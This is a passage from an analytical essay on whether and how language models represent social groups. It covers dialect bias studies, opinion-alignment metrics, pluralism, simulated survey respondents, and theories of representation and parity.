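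Hofmann and colleagues found that language models linked African American English with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". These associations were more negative than any in surveys of American stereotypes going back to 1933. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the same models gave much more favorable descriptions. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

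The researchers then asked the models to make decisions. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The occupations they linked most strongly with standard English included professor, psychologist and economist, while those for African American English included cook, soldier and guard. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a defendant's tweet, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when it was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. These results show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but they don't predict real verdicts, because no court decides a case on a single tweet.

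Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English. They also showed less prejudice when prompts named African Americans, but more when prompts gave only text in the dialect. Human feedback had a similarly uneven effect. The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback, and rated the adjectives each produced from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.2 to 1.0 when prompts named African Americans, but stayed at about −1 when they gave only the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers had worked to remove open racism, while common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat African American English and standard American English equally.

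Newer models have the same problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one experiment the models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts that Törnberg had written in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by 31 percentage points on average. But when Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography in another experiment, all 19 were more likely to call a person with a typically Black name hireable, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias that outsiders can most easily check. The hiring question used only 15 pairs of texts, which Törnberg constructed from a list of dialect features, so the size of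 the dialect gap may not hold for people's real writing.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found that the bias grows when a model compares two writers directly, as it might when ranking job applicants. The researchers had three models rate matched tweets on 12 traits, first separately and then in pairs. DeepSeek-V3's average bias rose by about half in the paired comparisons. Telling DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o-mini which dialect each tweet in a pair was in increased the bias further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, who had found less prejudice when they made the group explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect. Developers may have trained models to speak well of African Americans without training them to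 speak well of the dialect some African Americans write in.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to correct the bias with data. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 1,600 matched pairs, teaching it to give each tweet in African American English the score it had already given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the bias shrank for half the traits and grew for several others. Results were mixed in side-by-side comparisons. This fairly direct test of adding a group's text with better labels was at best a partial success, though a larger model or more pairs might produce better results.

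One study does suggest that coverage matters. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) measured how ten models judged the same 260 statements in four varieties of English when the speaker was a would-be tenant, neighbor or roommate. The models predicted text in African American English and Nigerian Pidgin worst, and linked these two varieties most strongly with negative words. They predicted formal Nigerian English best, and linked it with fewer negative words than they did standard American English. Poor prediction and negative judgment had a correlation of 0.92, but across only four varieties. The effects were small, and a language model had written the Nigerian sentences.

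Poor coverage of a dialect in training data may well contribute to a model's prejudice against its speakers, but better understanding of the dialect has not been enough to remove it. The larger models that Hofmann and colleagues tested understood the dialect better but were not fairer to its speakers. Abdullah and Orji describe another case, in which native speakers of several varieties of English judged replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 understood the varieties better, but its replies were more stereotyping, by 18 percentage points.

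A model's ability in a language is also weak evidence that it knows what the speakers value, since it may have learned the language partly from text they did not write, such as the translated examples in Aya or the companies' imitations in C4. Even good data on how a group talks may lead to the wrong conclusion about what it wants. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Those users may want a model to understand their dialect without imitating it.

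### Who benefits from better accuracy

Face recognition can serve the person in front of the camera or someone watching that person. If a phone doesn't recognize its owner, better data from people who look like the owner clearly helps. The benefit is less clear when police use the technology. Suppose police photograph 1,000 members of a minority at a lawful protest, and a system names 650 of them correctly, gives 50 the wrong name and fails to match the rest. The vendor adds more faces from the minority to its training data, and the system now names 980 correctly and 5 wrongly. It gives 45 fewer people the wrong name, so fewer people who weren't there fall under suspicion by mistake. But the police can now identify 330 more protesters, who may have had good reason to stay anonymous.

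Leaving a group's faces out of a face-recognition system's training data would not stop police from using the system on that group. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 US police departments that found African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and to be subjected to face-recognition searches. The police networks covered at least 117 million Americans, whether or not the vendors' training data included people like them. If police will search for someone anyway, an inaccurate system can be worse for that person than an accurate one, because it may lead to their arrest for someone else's crime. Better data can reduce that risk, but only a limit on the searches would protect protesters.

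Even when nobody uses a model against a group, the group may gain little from the improvement. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, work through an invented case, based on their experience of research with communities. Thuy, an activist in Vietnam, accepts a single payment to label photographs of Vietnamese cultural objects for a company's image generator. She hopes the world will see her culture more accurately. Even if her work does improve the model, several things may stand between the improvement and a better life for her community:

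- The company may charge for the model, so that Thuy's neighbors have to pay for an improvement that depended on her labor. She has no share in the data or the model.
- People may lack a reliable internet connection or be unable to use the interface.
- If others use the model, for example to make advertisements with accurate Vietnamese scenes, the community benefits only if greater visibility leads to political or economic gains. Dalal and colleagues cite media scholars who find that visibility alone does not bring these about.

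Amber Craig's warning about companies selling Māori knowledge back to Māori people is a real-world version of the first item.

A better model could also leave the community worse off. A textbook publisher that once paid Vietnamese advisers might generate its pictures instead. People could use more convincing images of Vietnamese people for impersonation or pornography. The company could restrict such uses, but that might cost it money, and Thuy has no way to make it do so. Because the case is invented, it can't show how often any of this happens. It is more useful for suggesting questions to ask a company that promises a community benefits in return for its data.

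Dalal and colleagues do not conclude that communities should stay out, because exclusion harms them too. Image generators already produce inaccurate and insulting pictures of ethnic minorities and disabled people, and will probably continue to without those groups' help. In medicine, the harm can be physical. Buolamwini and Gebru compare unrepresentative medical data with clinical trials that left groups out and produced treatments that did not work well for them. They also note that developers can't measure how well a melanoma detector works on different kinds of skin unless someone labels the images by skin type. A patient with dark skin has a strong interest in the developer collecting and labeling those images, even if the company pays contributors badly and keeps all the profits. What the patient gains still depends on whether a nearby clinic has the detector and what it charges.

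## How faithfully models reproduce a group's views

Researchers judge how well a model reproduces a group's views by comparing its answers with those the group's members give. They can't use an ordinary error rate, as they could for a skin-cancer detector, because a question such as whether gun laws should be stricter has no test like a biopsy to show which answer is right.

### How researchers measure a model's "opinions"

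To measure how faithfully a model reproduces a group's views, researchers usually give it a multiple-choice question from an opinion survey. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the letters that label the options. Researchers scale the probabilities of those letters to add up to 100% and compare them with the percentages of people who chose each option.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made this comparison with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move between answer options, and how far, to turn the model's percentages into the group's. For each question, they divided this distance by the largest possible distance and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. The final score is the average over all questions.

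Suppose a survey asks how much crime worries people. In one group, 50% say "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and nobody "not at all". A model puts all its probability on "a fair amount". To match the group, half of that probability has to move one step up and a fifth one step down, so the distance is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. With four options the largest possible distance is 3, so the score is 1 − 0.7/3 = 0.77. A model that always answers "not at all" would score 1 − (0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1)/3 = 0.23. It makes sense that the first model scores higher, but 0.77 is generous for a model that never gives the answers that 70% of the group chose.

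Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and compared the models' answers with those of the American public and 60 demographic groups. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

Models fine-tuned on human feedback generally matched groups' views less closely than base models, which have only gone through pretraining. The base models came closest to the views of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's fine-tuned models came closest to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. But one of these fine-tuned models, text-davinci-003, scored lower than the base model davinci for both conservatives (0.683 against 0.773) and liberals (0.721 against 0.774). Its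 score was lower even for liberals because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while real liberals disagree with one another much more than that.

All nine models poorly matched the views of people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers. OpenAI had reported that almost none of the annotators for InstructGPT were over 65, which may have contributed. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the base models, which were trained without annotators, had the same weakness. When Santurkar and colleagues told the models to answer as members of a particular group, the match usually improved by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained.

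### Three forms of pluralism

A model with a perfect score on this measure might still not give users what they want. Someone who asks a chatbot about gun control probably wants an account of the debate, not one opinion drawn at random from the population. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic. The differences show up in a hypothetical town where 60% of people want to keep a street open to cars, 30% want to close it, and 10% want to close it only on weekends.

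- **Distributional pluralism:** The model gives each answer as often as the population does. It argues for cars in 60% of conversations, for closure in 30% and for weekend closure in 10%.
- **Overton pluralism:** The model presents every reasonable answer each time, so every user hears all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
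- **Steerable pluralism:** The model faithfully adopts a perspective when someone requests it. A user can ask for the case for weekend closure and get the one its supporters would make.

Distributional pluralism is the closest of the three to descriptive representation, because the model's answers resemble those of a sample of the townspeople. Santurkar and colleagues' score measures this resemblance. Steerable pluralism also involves resemblance, but to one group at a time, and the person asking need not belong to that group. An Overton-pluralistic answer lays out the town's disagreements, and can present a position held by 10% as clearly as one held by 60%. It also presents a minority's case to people who may never have heard it, which is a small part of what a substantive representative does. A model could provide all three kinds of pluralism without anyone in the town having agreed to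 let it represent them.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that each form also has drawbacks. A model that matches a population will repeat the population's harmful opinions at the rate people hold them. Steering toward a broadly defined group can produce stereotypes. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad decision can make a fringe claim look as well supported as an established one.

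Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, introduced OvertonBench, a test of Overton pluralism. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 questions. For each question, participants wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as holding one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it rate the answer at least 4 on average, and the score is the share of viewpoints covered.

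The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 0.33, or two out of six. They also calculated a weighted score, which counts people instead of viewpoints. The same answer would score 0.66 on that measure.

The models' average scores on OvertonBench ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score only to 0.69, so no model represented nearly a third of the viewpoints well. On the weighted score, an answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would get 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which would make an average rating of 4 harder to reach. OvertonBench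 measures whether people feel represented, so it partly tests acceptance, the standard for symbolic representation.

Developers who worry about political bias often try to make their models neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven of the models on 15 political questions for which an earlier study had measured perceived bias. Models that people had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (correlation −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish much, but the result makes sense because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most of the debate.

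OvertonBench tested models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may do better. The benchmark also treats Americans as a single population, so it could miss a model that presents several American views of abortion but only one Catholic view. Wu and Bodhwani, who reviewed research available by October 2026, found no eligible study of Overton pluralism within a country's separate demographic groups.

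### How fine-tuning narrows a model's answers

Later studies have confirmed that fine-tuning tends to reduce variety. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on seven datasets, most of which recorded how people's answers varied. The fine-tuned version was further from the target percentages in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was a task about random draws from an urn, which involved no human opinions.

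Fine-tuned models were also worse at adapting to examples. The researchers gave models several outputs from one source, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and had them predict the next one. Fine-tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in seven. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answers someone would prefer, which is close to what developers fine-tune models to do.

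This is partly because developers usually reward a model for the answer annotators like best, which does little to preserve the second most popular one. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues instead fine-tuned base models on more than 40 data sources in which many different outputs were acceptable, training them to predict each output from a description and the outputs before it. These models matched human and other target percentages at least as well as the base models in 20 of 21 comparisons. They generally did worse than ordinary fine-tuned models on standard tests of ability, so a developer who used only this method would get a less useful model.

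Fine-tuned models may still contain a good deal of information about what people think. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of base and fine-tuned models on 59 questions from a Pew survey about the economy. In one task, models wrote free-form answers as members of a group, such as Republicans or Protestants, and a second model sorted the answers into the survey's options. In the other, they estimated what percentage of the group would choose each option.

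In all three pairs, the base model was better at answering as group members. The fine-tuned model was better at estimating the percentages in two pairs, and the smallest pair was about even. When the largest fine-tuned model answered as group members, it put 43% of the answers under the wrong options, compared with 27% for its base version. When it estimated the percentages, it misplaced about 19%, compared with 22% for the base version. Claude Opus 4.6, which did only the estimation task, misplaced 14%. An even split across the options would have misplaced 27%.

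A model that estimates Protestants' views accurately can provide useful information about them, but that accuracy is not the resemblance that descriptive representation requires. A pollster can likewise predict a town's vote without resembling its residents. Grief-Albert and colleagues could not check whether the largest commercial models follow the same pattern, because developers don't release the base versions of those models.

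A model can also be close to every group on average while getting the differences between groups wrong. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) used the World Values Survey to divide people in five countries into up to 687 groups by characteristics such as age, sex and education. It compared the groups' answers on happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust with those of several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The median score was 0.83 on essentially the same measure that Santurkar and colleagues used.

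That score is less impressive than it looks, because giving every group the survey's average answer would have done as well or better in 157 of 164 tests. Da Silva and colleagues also measured whether the groups that were most alike in the survey were most alike in the model's answers. The median score was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect. The models' answers showed very little of the survey's pattern of who disagreed with whom, at least on these four questions and with prompts in English.

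The researchers then fine-tuned six models on other questions from the same survey, using either German or Mexican answers. Training on the Mexican answers moved the models closer to Mexico's average, but it did not make them more accurate overall at reproducing the views of groups within Mexico, and it made them worse at reproducing how much those groups differ. This may be because the training used national figures as the correct answers, which contain no information about divisions inside the country. A developer could use the same method to make a model sound more like an average member of a community without learning anything about the community's disagreements.

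### Why varied training data need not give varied output

A model can learn from many kinds of people and still produce only a few kinds of answer. *Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen. A generator receives a series of examples from an unknown set, such as the set of all animal pictures. It succeeds if, after some finite number of examples, everything it produces is new and belongs to the set. Suppose a third of the examples are cats, a third dogs and a third rabbits. A generator that produces only new pictures of cats still succeeds, because the goal doesn't require variety.

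Peale and colleagues therefore add a second requirement. At every step, the probability that the generator produces a member of a group must be close to that group's share of the distinct examples so far. They prove that a generator can always meet both requirements if there are finitely many candidate sets and finitely many groups that don't overlap. Proportional output can still be harder than valid output. In one case with two groups, a generator can guarantee valid output after a fixed number of examples, but no fixed number is enough to guarantee output that is both valid and proportional.

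Peale and colleagues also prove a limit on what a computer can do. No generator can produce proportional output in every case if, at each step, it can make only a finite number of yes-or-no checks on whether an item belongs to a candidate set or to a group. Earlier researchers had shown that such checks are enough to produce valid output eventually.

Real language models differ from this generator because pretraining rewards them for giving each possible continuation a probability close to its frequency in the data, as Sorensen and colleagues point out in their paper on pluralism. This probably helps explain why base models keep more variety than fine-tuned ones. The theory is most useful for showing that developers have to pursue and test proportional output as a separate goal.

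A model that meets Peale and colleagues' definition might still do little for a small group. The definition requires output to match the proportions of the training data, even if those differ from the population's. African American English makes up 0.007% of the RedPajama collection, so it would appear in about one in 14,000 documents from a model that matched that collection. The definition also allows a model to leave out groups that make up a tiny fraction of the data, and it doesn't require variety within a group. An image generator could show women in half its pictures and meet the definition even if they all looked nearly the same.

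### Models as stand-ins for people

John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign used a computer simulation that divided American voters into 480 types, such as "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (Simmons and Hare, 2023) describes this simulation and explains why language models have renewed interest in the idea. Fewer than 10% of people now respond to even the best American telephone surveys, and a large survey still reaches few people of any narrowly defined type. A language model can answer as any type of person, as often as a researcher likes, for very little money.

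*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested how well models imitate members of a group. The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers told four models, including GPT-4, to answer from the perspective of each identity. They used six measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or to outsiders' imitations of them.

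One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Results for the other identities were less consistent, and the effect did not appear on tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Blind people presumably have the same sorts of reasons for their views on immigration as everyone else, though a sighted person might imagine that blindness shapes those views in this way.

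Wang and colleagues trace the problem to how identity appears in online text. Blind people who write about immigration rarely mention that they are blind, so a model trained on their posts can't connect those posts with blindness. The words "blind person" appear mostly in text about blind people, much of it written by sighted people. When a user tells the model to answer as a blind person, it therefore draws more on text about blind people than on text by them. The problem also affects white Americans, who seldom mention their own race.

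To address this, the researchers tried identifying people by name, because text more often appears with its author's name than with a statement of the author's identity. They told the models to answer as someone with a typically Black name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of as "a Black man". The answers often moved closer to those of Black participants but did not fully match them. Names made less difference for white people, and the method can't be used for blind people, because no name indicates blindness.

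This mechanism limits what a developer can achieve by collecting more of a group's writing. A million more posts by blind people would improve a model's general knowledge, but they would not change what it associates with the words "blind person" unless the developer recorded who wrote them. OpinionGPT's training forums linked posts to groups, which may help explain its better match on single questions. Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained this way.

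In the same study, 100 answers from a model were less varied than 100 answers from members of the group on nearly every measure. For example, the models tended to describe being non-binary as a struggle to have one's pronouns respected, while human participants gave more varied accounts, including one from someone who uses both "he" and "they". Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output did not solve the problem, because the text became incoherent before it was as varied as people's answers.

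The comparisons between base and fine-tuned models suggest that fine-tuning causes more of the flattening than pretraining does. Wang and colleagues instead blame pretraining, which they say favors the most likely text, and they expect newer models to have the same fault. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations because all four models had been fine-tuned. If fine-tuning is mainly responsible, a method like Spectrum Tuning could make a group's simulated members more varied. The model still could not identify which texts the group's members wrote, which is a separate problem.

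Understating the differences within groups can also exaggerate the differences between them. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, the gap is 20 percentage points. If a model gives every member their group's majority view, support becomes 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. *Mitigating identity essentialism in LLM agents with longitudinal life trajectories* (2026) found that simulated people with fixed demographic profiles differed too much between groups and too little within them. Grief-Albert and colleagues' fine-tuned models made the differences between groups about twice as large as in the survey.

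Other models understate the differences between groups instead. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2% of the size of its error, and did not reliably move them toward the new group's real views. Race had the weakest effect. Before cultural fine-tuning, most of the models da Silva and colleagues tested also made groups too similar. Whether a model exaggerates or ignores group differences seems to depend on the model, the topic and how researchers ask, so a fixed adjustment can't correct for it.

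Demographic labels may also be a poor guide to people's views. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, grouped people by the values that seemed to explain their judgments. These groups predicted judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups did. A model that gives a sharply different answer for each demographic label is probably relying on stereotypes, although giving much the same answer for every label may mean it is wrong about some groups.

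### Where simulated samples work

Researchers who favor simulation can cite a *Nature* study described by Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants, including tests of how different messages changed people's attitudes. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real results, even for experiments not yet published when its training data ended, so the model was not just repeating results from that data.

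GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, and it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. An experiment's result is a difference between two averages, so a model can correctly predict that one message will persuade more people than another even if its simulated people are all caricatures.

Training on real people's answers improves simulations further. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. After they fine-tuned a model on this data, its predictions for new studies were 36% closer to the spread of human responses. This is good evidence that a model can learn to reproduce the variety in people's answers when its training data links each answer to the person who gave it.

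Training models to predict people's opinions may work better for some groups than for others. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) reports on models trained to predict the opinions of individual Swiss candidates, German parties and American voters from their known positions. This training generally worked better than the alternatives, but the models did consistently worse on people and parties of the center and right, and they had trouble predicting neutral answers.

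Bickley recommends simulation for generating ideas and for pilot studies, but warns that it may fail on new issues and for communities with little presence online. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* similarly favors combining model predictions with human data over replacing people. Researchers can check a simulated group's accuracy only by asking real members. Simulation would be most useful for communities that surveys rarely reach, but researchers have little data on those communities to check the answers against.

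## What it would take for a model to act in a group's interests

A model that reproduced a group's views perfectly would only resemble the group, whereas substantive representation requires action. Pitkin defines it as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them", and a representative can meet one of these conditions without the other. A guardian can act in a ward's interest by investing the ward's money well, yet be unresponsive because they never ask what the ward wants. A clerk who follows a client's ruinous instructions exactly is responsive but fails to act in the client's interest.

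### Opinions, perspectives and interests

The political theorist Iris Marion Young distinguished interests, opinions and perspectives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. People's interests are the things that determine their life prospects, such as material resources. Their opinions are their values, principles and priorities. Their perspectives are the social meanings they bring to a discussion, which show in the questions they ask. Suppose a bus company plans to end a night route. A cleaner who works late has an interest in getting home cheaply and safely. Her opinion may still be that the company should balance its budget. Her perspective might lead her to ask how people who finish work at 2 a.m. will travel, which nobody else at the meeting had considered.

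Comparisons between models and surveys mostly concern opinions. A model could predict the cleaner's view of the budget without ever raising the question about 2 a.m. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young argues that including different groups in a decision brings their interests into account and also adds to what everyone knows about how society works and what a policy is likely to do.

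Theorists disagree about what an interest is. On a subjective account, it is whatever a person wants. On an objective account, some things are good for people "quite apart from what they happen to want", in Pitkin's words. The British philosopher Brian Barry proposed that a policy is in someone's interest if it increases that person's opportunities to get what they want. On Barry's account, money and literacy are in almost everyone's interest, and nobody has to judge what people ought to do with them.

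Researchers don't agree enough on what interests are to measure them, so many political scientists study expressed preferences instead. AI researchers often do the same. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

### Delegates and trustees

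If wants and welfare can differ, a representative sometimes has to choose between them. A delegate follows the group's expressed wishes, and a trustee follows his or her own judgment of what is best. The British politician Edmund Burke defended trustees in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol. He told them that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion "betrays, instead of serving" them. James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, is most often associated with delegates. He warned that enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge.

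Pitkin thought both sides were right about what the word "represent" requires. The representative must really act, which takes independence. But the people represented can judge for themselves, and the representative should act so that they do not object to what is done in their name. They need not have given an instruction, provided their wishes are "potentially there and potentially relevant". The representative can occasionally clash with them, but not seriously and persistently.

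Suppose a model advises people in a neighborhood where banks refused loans for decades. When an unexpected bill arrives, most residents want to borrow from the nearest same-day lender, which charges very high interest. A new credit union would lend to most of them at a far lower cost but takes three days. A delegate model would find the same-day lender, while a trustee model would send everyone to the credit union, including someone whose electricity will be cut off tomorrow. A model that followed Pitkin would ask when the bill is due, explain the difference in cost, and help with whichever loan the person chose.

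This compromise works because the resident makes the final decision. The choice is harder when a model decides on someone's behalf. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), Fulay, Zhu and colleagues simulated such decisions with votes on American policy proposals. They had GPT-4o write biographies of invented voters. When acting as delegates, four models predicted how each voter would vote. When acting as trustees, the models scored from 0 to 100 how a "yes" and a "no" would affect the voter over time, and a formula turned the scores into a vote.

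In one version, the formula multiplied the short-term score by a weight, multiplied the long-term score by one minus that weight, and added the results. The voter does not choose the scores or the weight. Suppose the vote is on whether to limit carbon emissions, and a model scores "yes" at 40 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and "no" at 60 and 40. If the short term counts for 80%, "yes" gets 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46 and "no" gets 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56, so the vote is no. If the short term counts for 20%, "yes" wins by 64 to 44.

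On proposals that divide experts, trustee votes weighted toward the long term moved closer to each model's default, which is the answer it gave when the prompt mentioned no voter. For GPT-4o, the share of votes matching the default rose from 63% to 83%. Across the four models, that share rose from 19% to nearly 62% for Republican voters and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. It rose from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

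On proposals where experts largely agree, trustee votes usually came closer to the experts. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues present this as the main benefit of a trustee. But every model's default already agreed with the experts on these proposals, so a drift toward the default would have produced the same improvement. The experiment therefore can't distinguish good judgment about a voter's interests from a drift toward the model's default. Because the voters were invented, nobody could ask them whether the trustee votes served their interests.

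### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer trains a model on a minority's writing and survey answers until it expresses each opinion exactly as often as the minority's members do. An employer then uses it to sort job applications, and it recommends 20 of every 100 qualified applicants from the minority and 40 of every 100 from everyone else. The model passes any test of descriptive representation, yet it acts for the employer and against the group. Members who know it only as a chatbot might even see it as a symbol of their community. The case is plausible, since Hofmann and colleagues found that models able to predict African American English well still matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs.

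Suppose a model has learned housing law from statutes and court decisions, but its training data contains no text by or about a small refugee community. A member of the community asks it, through an interpreter, about an eviction notice. The model asks whether she wants to stay or to leave with her deposit, finds that the landlord gave too little warning, and explains how to contest the notice. Although the model does not resemble her community, it serves her interest and responds to her wishes, so in her case it meets Pitkin's definition.

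It is less clear that the model represents the community. Helping tenants one at a time does nothing to win a housing policy they all need, and nobody has authorized the model or its developer to speak for them. The model may also miss questions that someone with the community's perspective would ask, such as whether relatives who share the flat could lose their home too.

The last case is a fishing village where the government offers to build a container port. Sixty percent of the residents want the jobs, and 40% want to protect the fishing grounds. A model that reproduces this split resembles the village. It can also advise both camps by helping each make its case. But it can't draft a single submission in "the village's interest" without taking a side, unless more information settles the disagreement. If residents disagree only about how many jobs the port would bring, a good forecast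 might settle it. If dockworkers would gain and fishers would lose, the village has two conflicting interests, and the question is who is authorized to choose between them.

Young similarly warned that a Latino representative might speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian Latinos. The political theorist Nadia Urbinati wants representatives to bring disagreements within a group into public debate rather than combine them into one position. Her approach could be easier to apply to a model that informs a decision than to one that makes it.

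### Accuracy and equal standing

Many researchers who work on including groups assume that an accurate portrayal serves them. Engelmann and Susser give three reasons to doubt it.

An accurate portrayal of a group needs a stable subject, and most social groups are not stable. People migrate, belong to several communities at once, and argue about what their traditions mean. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib describes a culture as a conversation among many voices across generations. A developer who fixes one version of a culture in a dataset favors some of those voices over others.

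Only some portrayals of a group can be checked for accuracy. Nobody can settle which form of Islam is the accurate one, but a model that names George Washington as Chile's liberator is wrong. A group's survey answers can also be stable enough to measure at a given time, even though they will change.

Engelmann and Susser also argue that nobody has clear authority to say which description of a group is right. Developers increasingly consult members of the group, but the institution running the consultation may still choose the participants, set the questions, and decide whether the answers change anything. If the participants disagree, conventional RLHF reduces their judgments to a single score. People may then feel pressure to fit a description that the group's most powerful members favored. These problems are a good reason to distrust a developer that certifies its own portrayal of a group,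 but they don't show that accuracy is the wrong goal.

That conclusion depends on their remaining argument, that an accurate portrayal can help keep a group's status low. The scholar Safiya Noble found that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. The results were roughly true of American doctors and nurses at the time, but they may also have reinforced the associations that keep women in jobs with lower pay and status. This argument applies even where nobody disputes the facts, so it doesn't depend on the claim that groups lack stable boundaries.

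Engelmann and Susser propose asking whether a portrayal is just, using a standard from the American philosopher Nancy Fraser. Her principle of *parity of participation* requires social arrangements that let all adults "interact with one another as peers". People need enough material resources to do so, and institutions must not treat some kinds of people as lesser. In Fraser's example, a Black Wall Street banker who can't get a taxi to stop has the resources but lacks equal standing.

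Fraser accepts a group's demand for recognition only if it meets two conditions. Claimants must show that prevailing norms deny them equal standing, as marriage laws that excluded same-sex couples did. The demand must also not subordinate anyone else, inside the group or outside it. A religious minority therefore can't use the principle to win recognition for practices that lower the standing of its women.

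Parity handles some cases better than accuracy does. The hiring model fails the parity standard even if it represents the minority well. A wrong recipe counts as an ordinary mistake under parity, unless such mistakes help make a culture look ridiculous or make it invisible. Parity also gives a developer grounds to refuse when a community's leaders want a model to teach that women should obey men, even if most members agree.

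It is less useful in Noble's case of doctors and nurses. Showing as many female doctors as male ones might weaken a stereotype, or it might hide an inequality that women want people to see. Engelmann and Susser accept that some arguments against inaccurate results are reasonable, including the loss of users' trust. Fraser holds that people can't calculate parity with a metric and have to debate it in public. A developer can't train a model toward such a standard, and someone still has to decide what the model will show while the debate continues.

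Parity between groups is also different from serving their interests. A model that gives everyone equally bad legal advice may put them on equal terms without making any of them better off. A group's urgent interests, such as getting the right dose of a drug, can also depend very little on how other people regard the group.

### Frequency and quality of portrayal

Developers can more easily count how often a group appears than judge whether its portrayal is just. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to create a CEO in the United States 30 times each. Women made up between 77% and 100% of each model's characters. Whether that is too many depends on the target. Women are 33.0% of current US chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and an equal split would be 50%.

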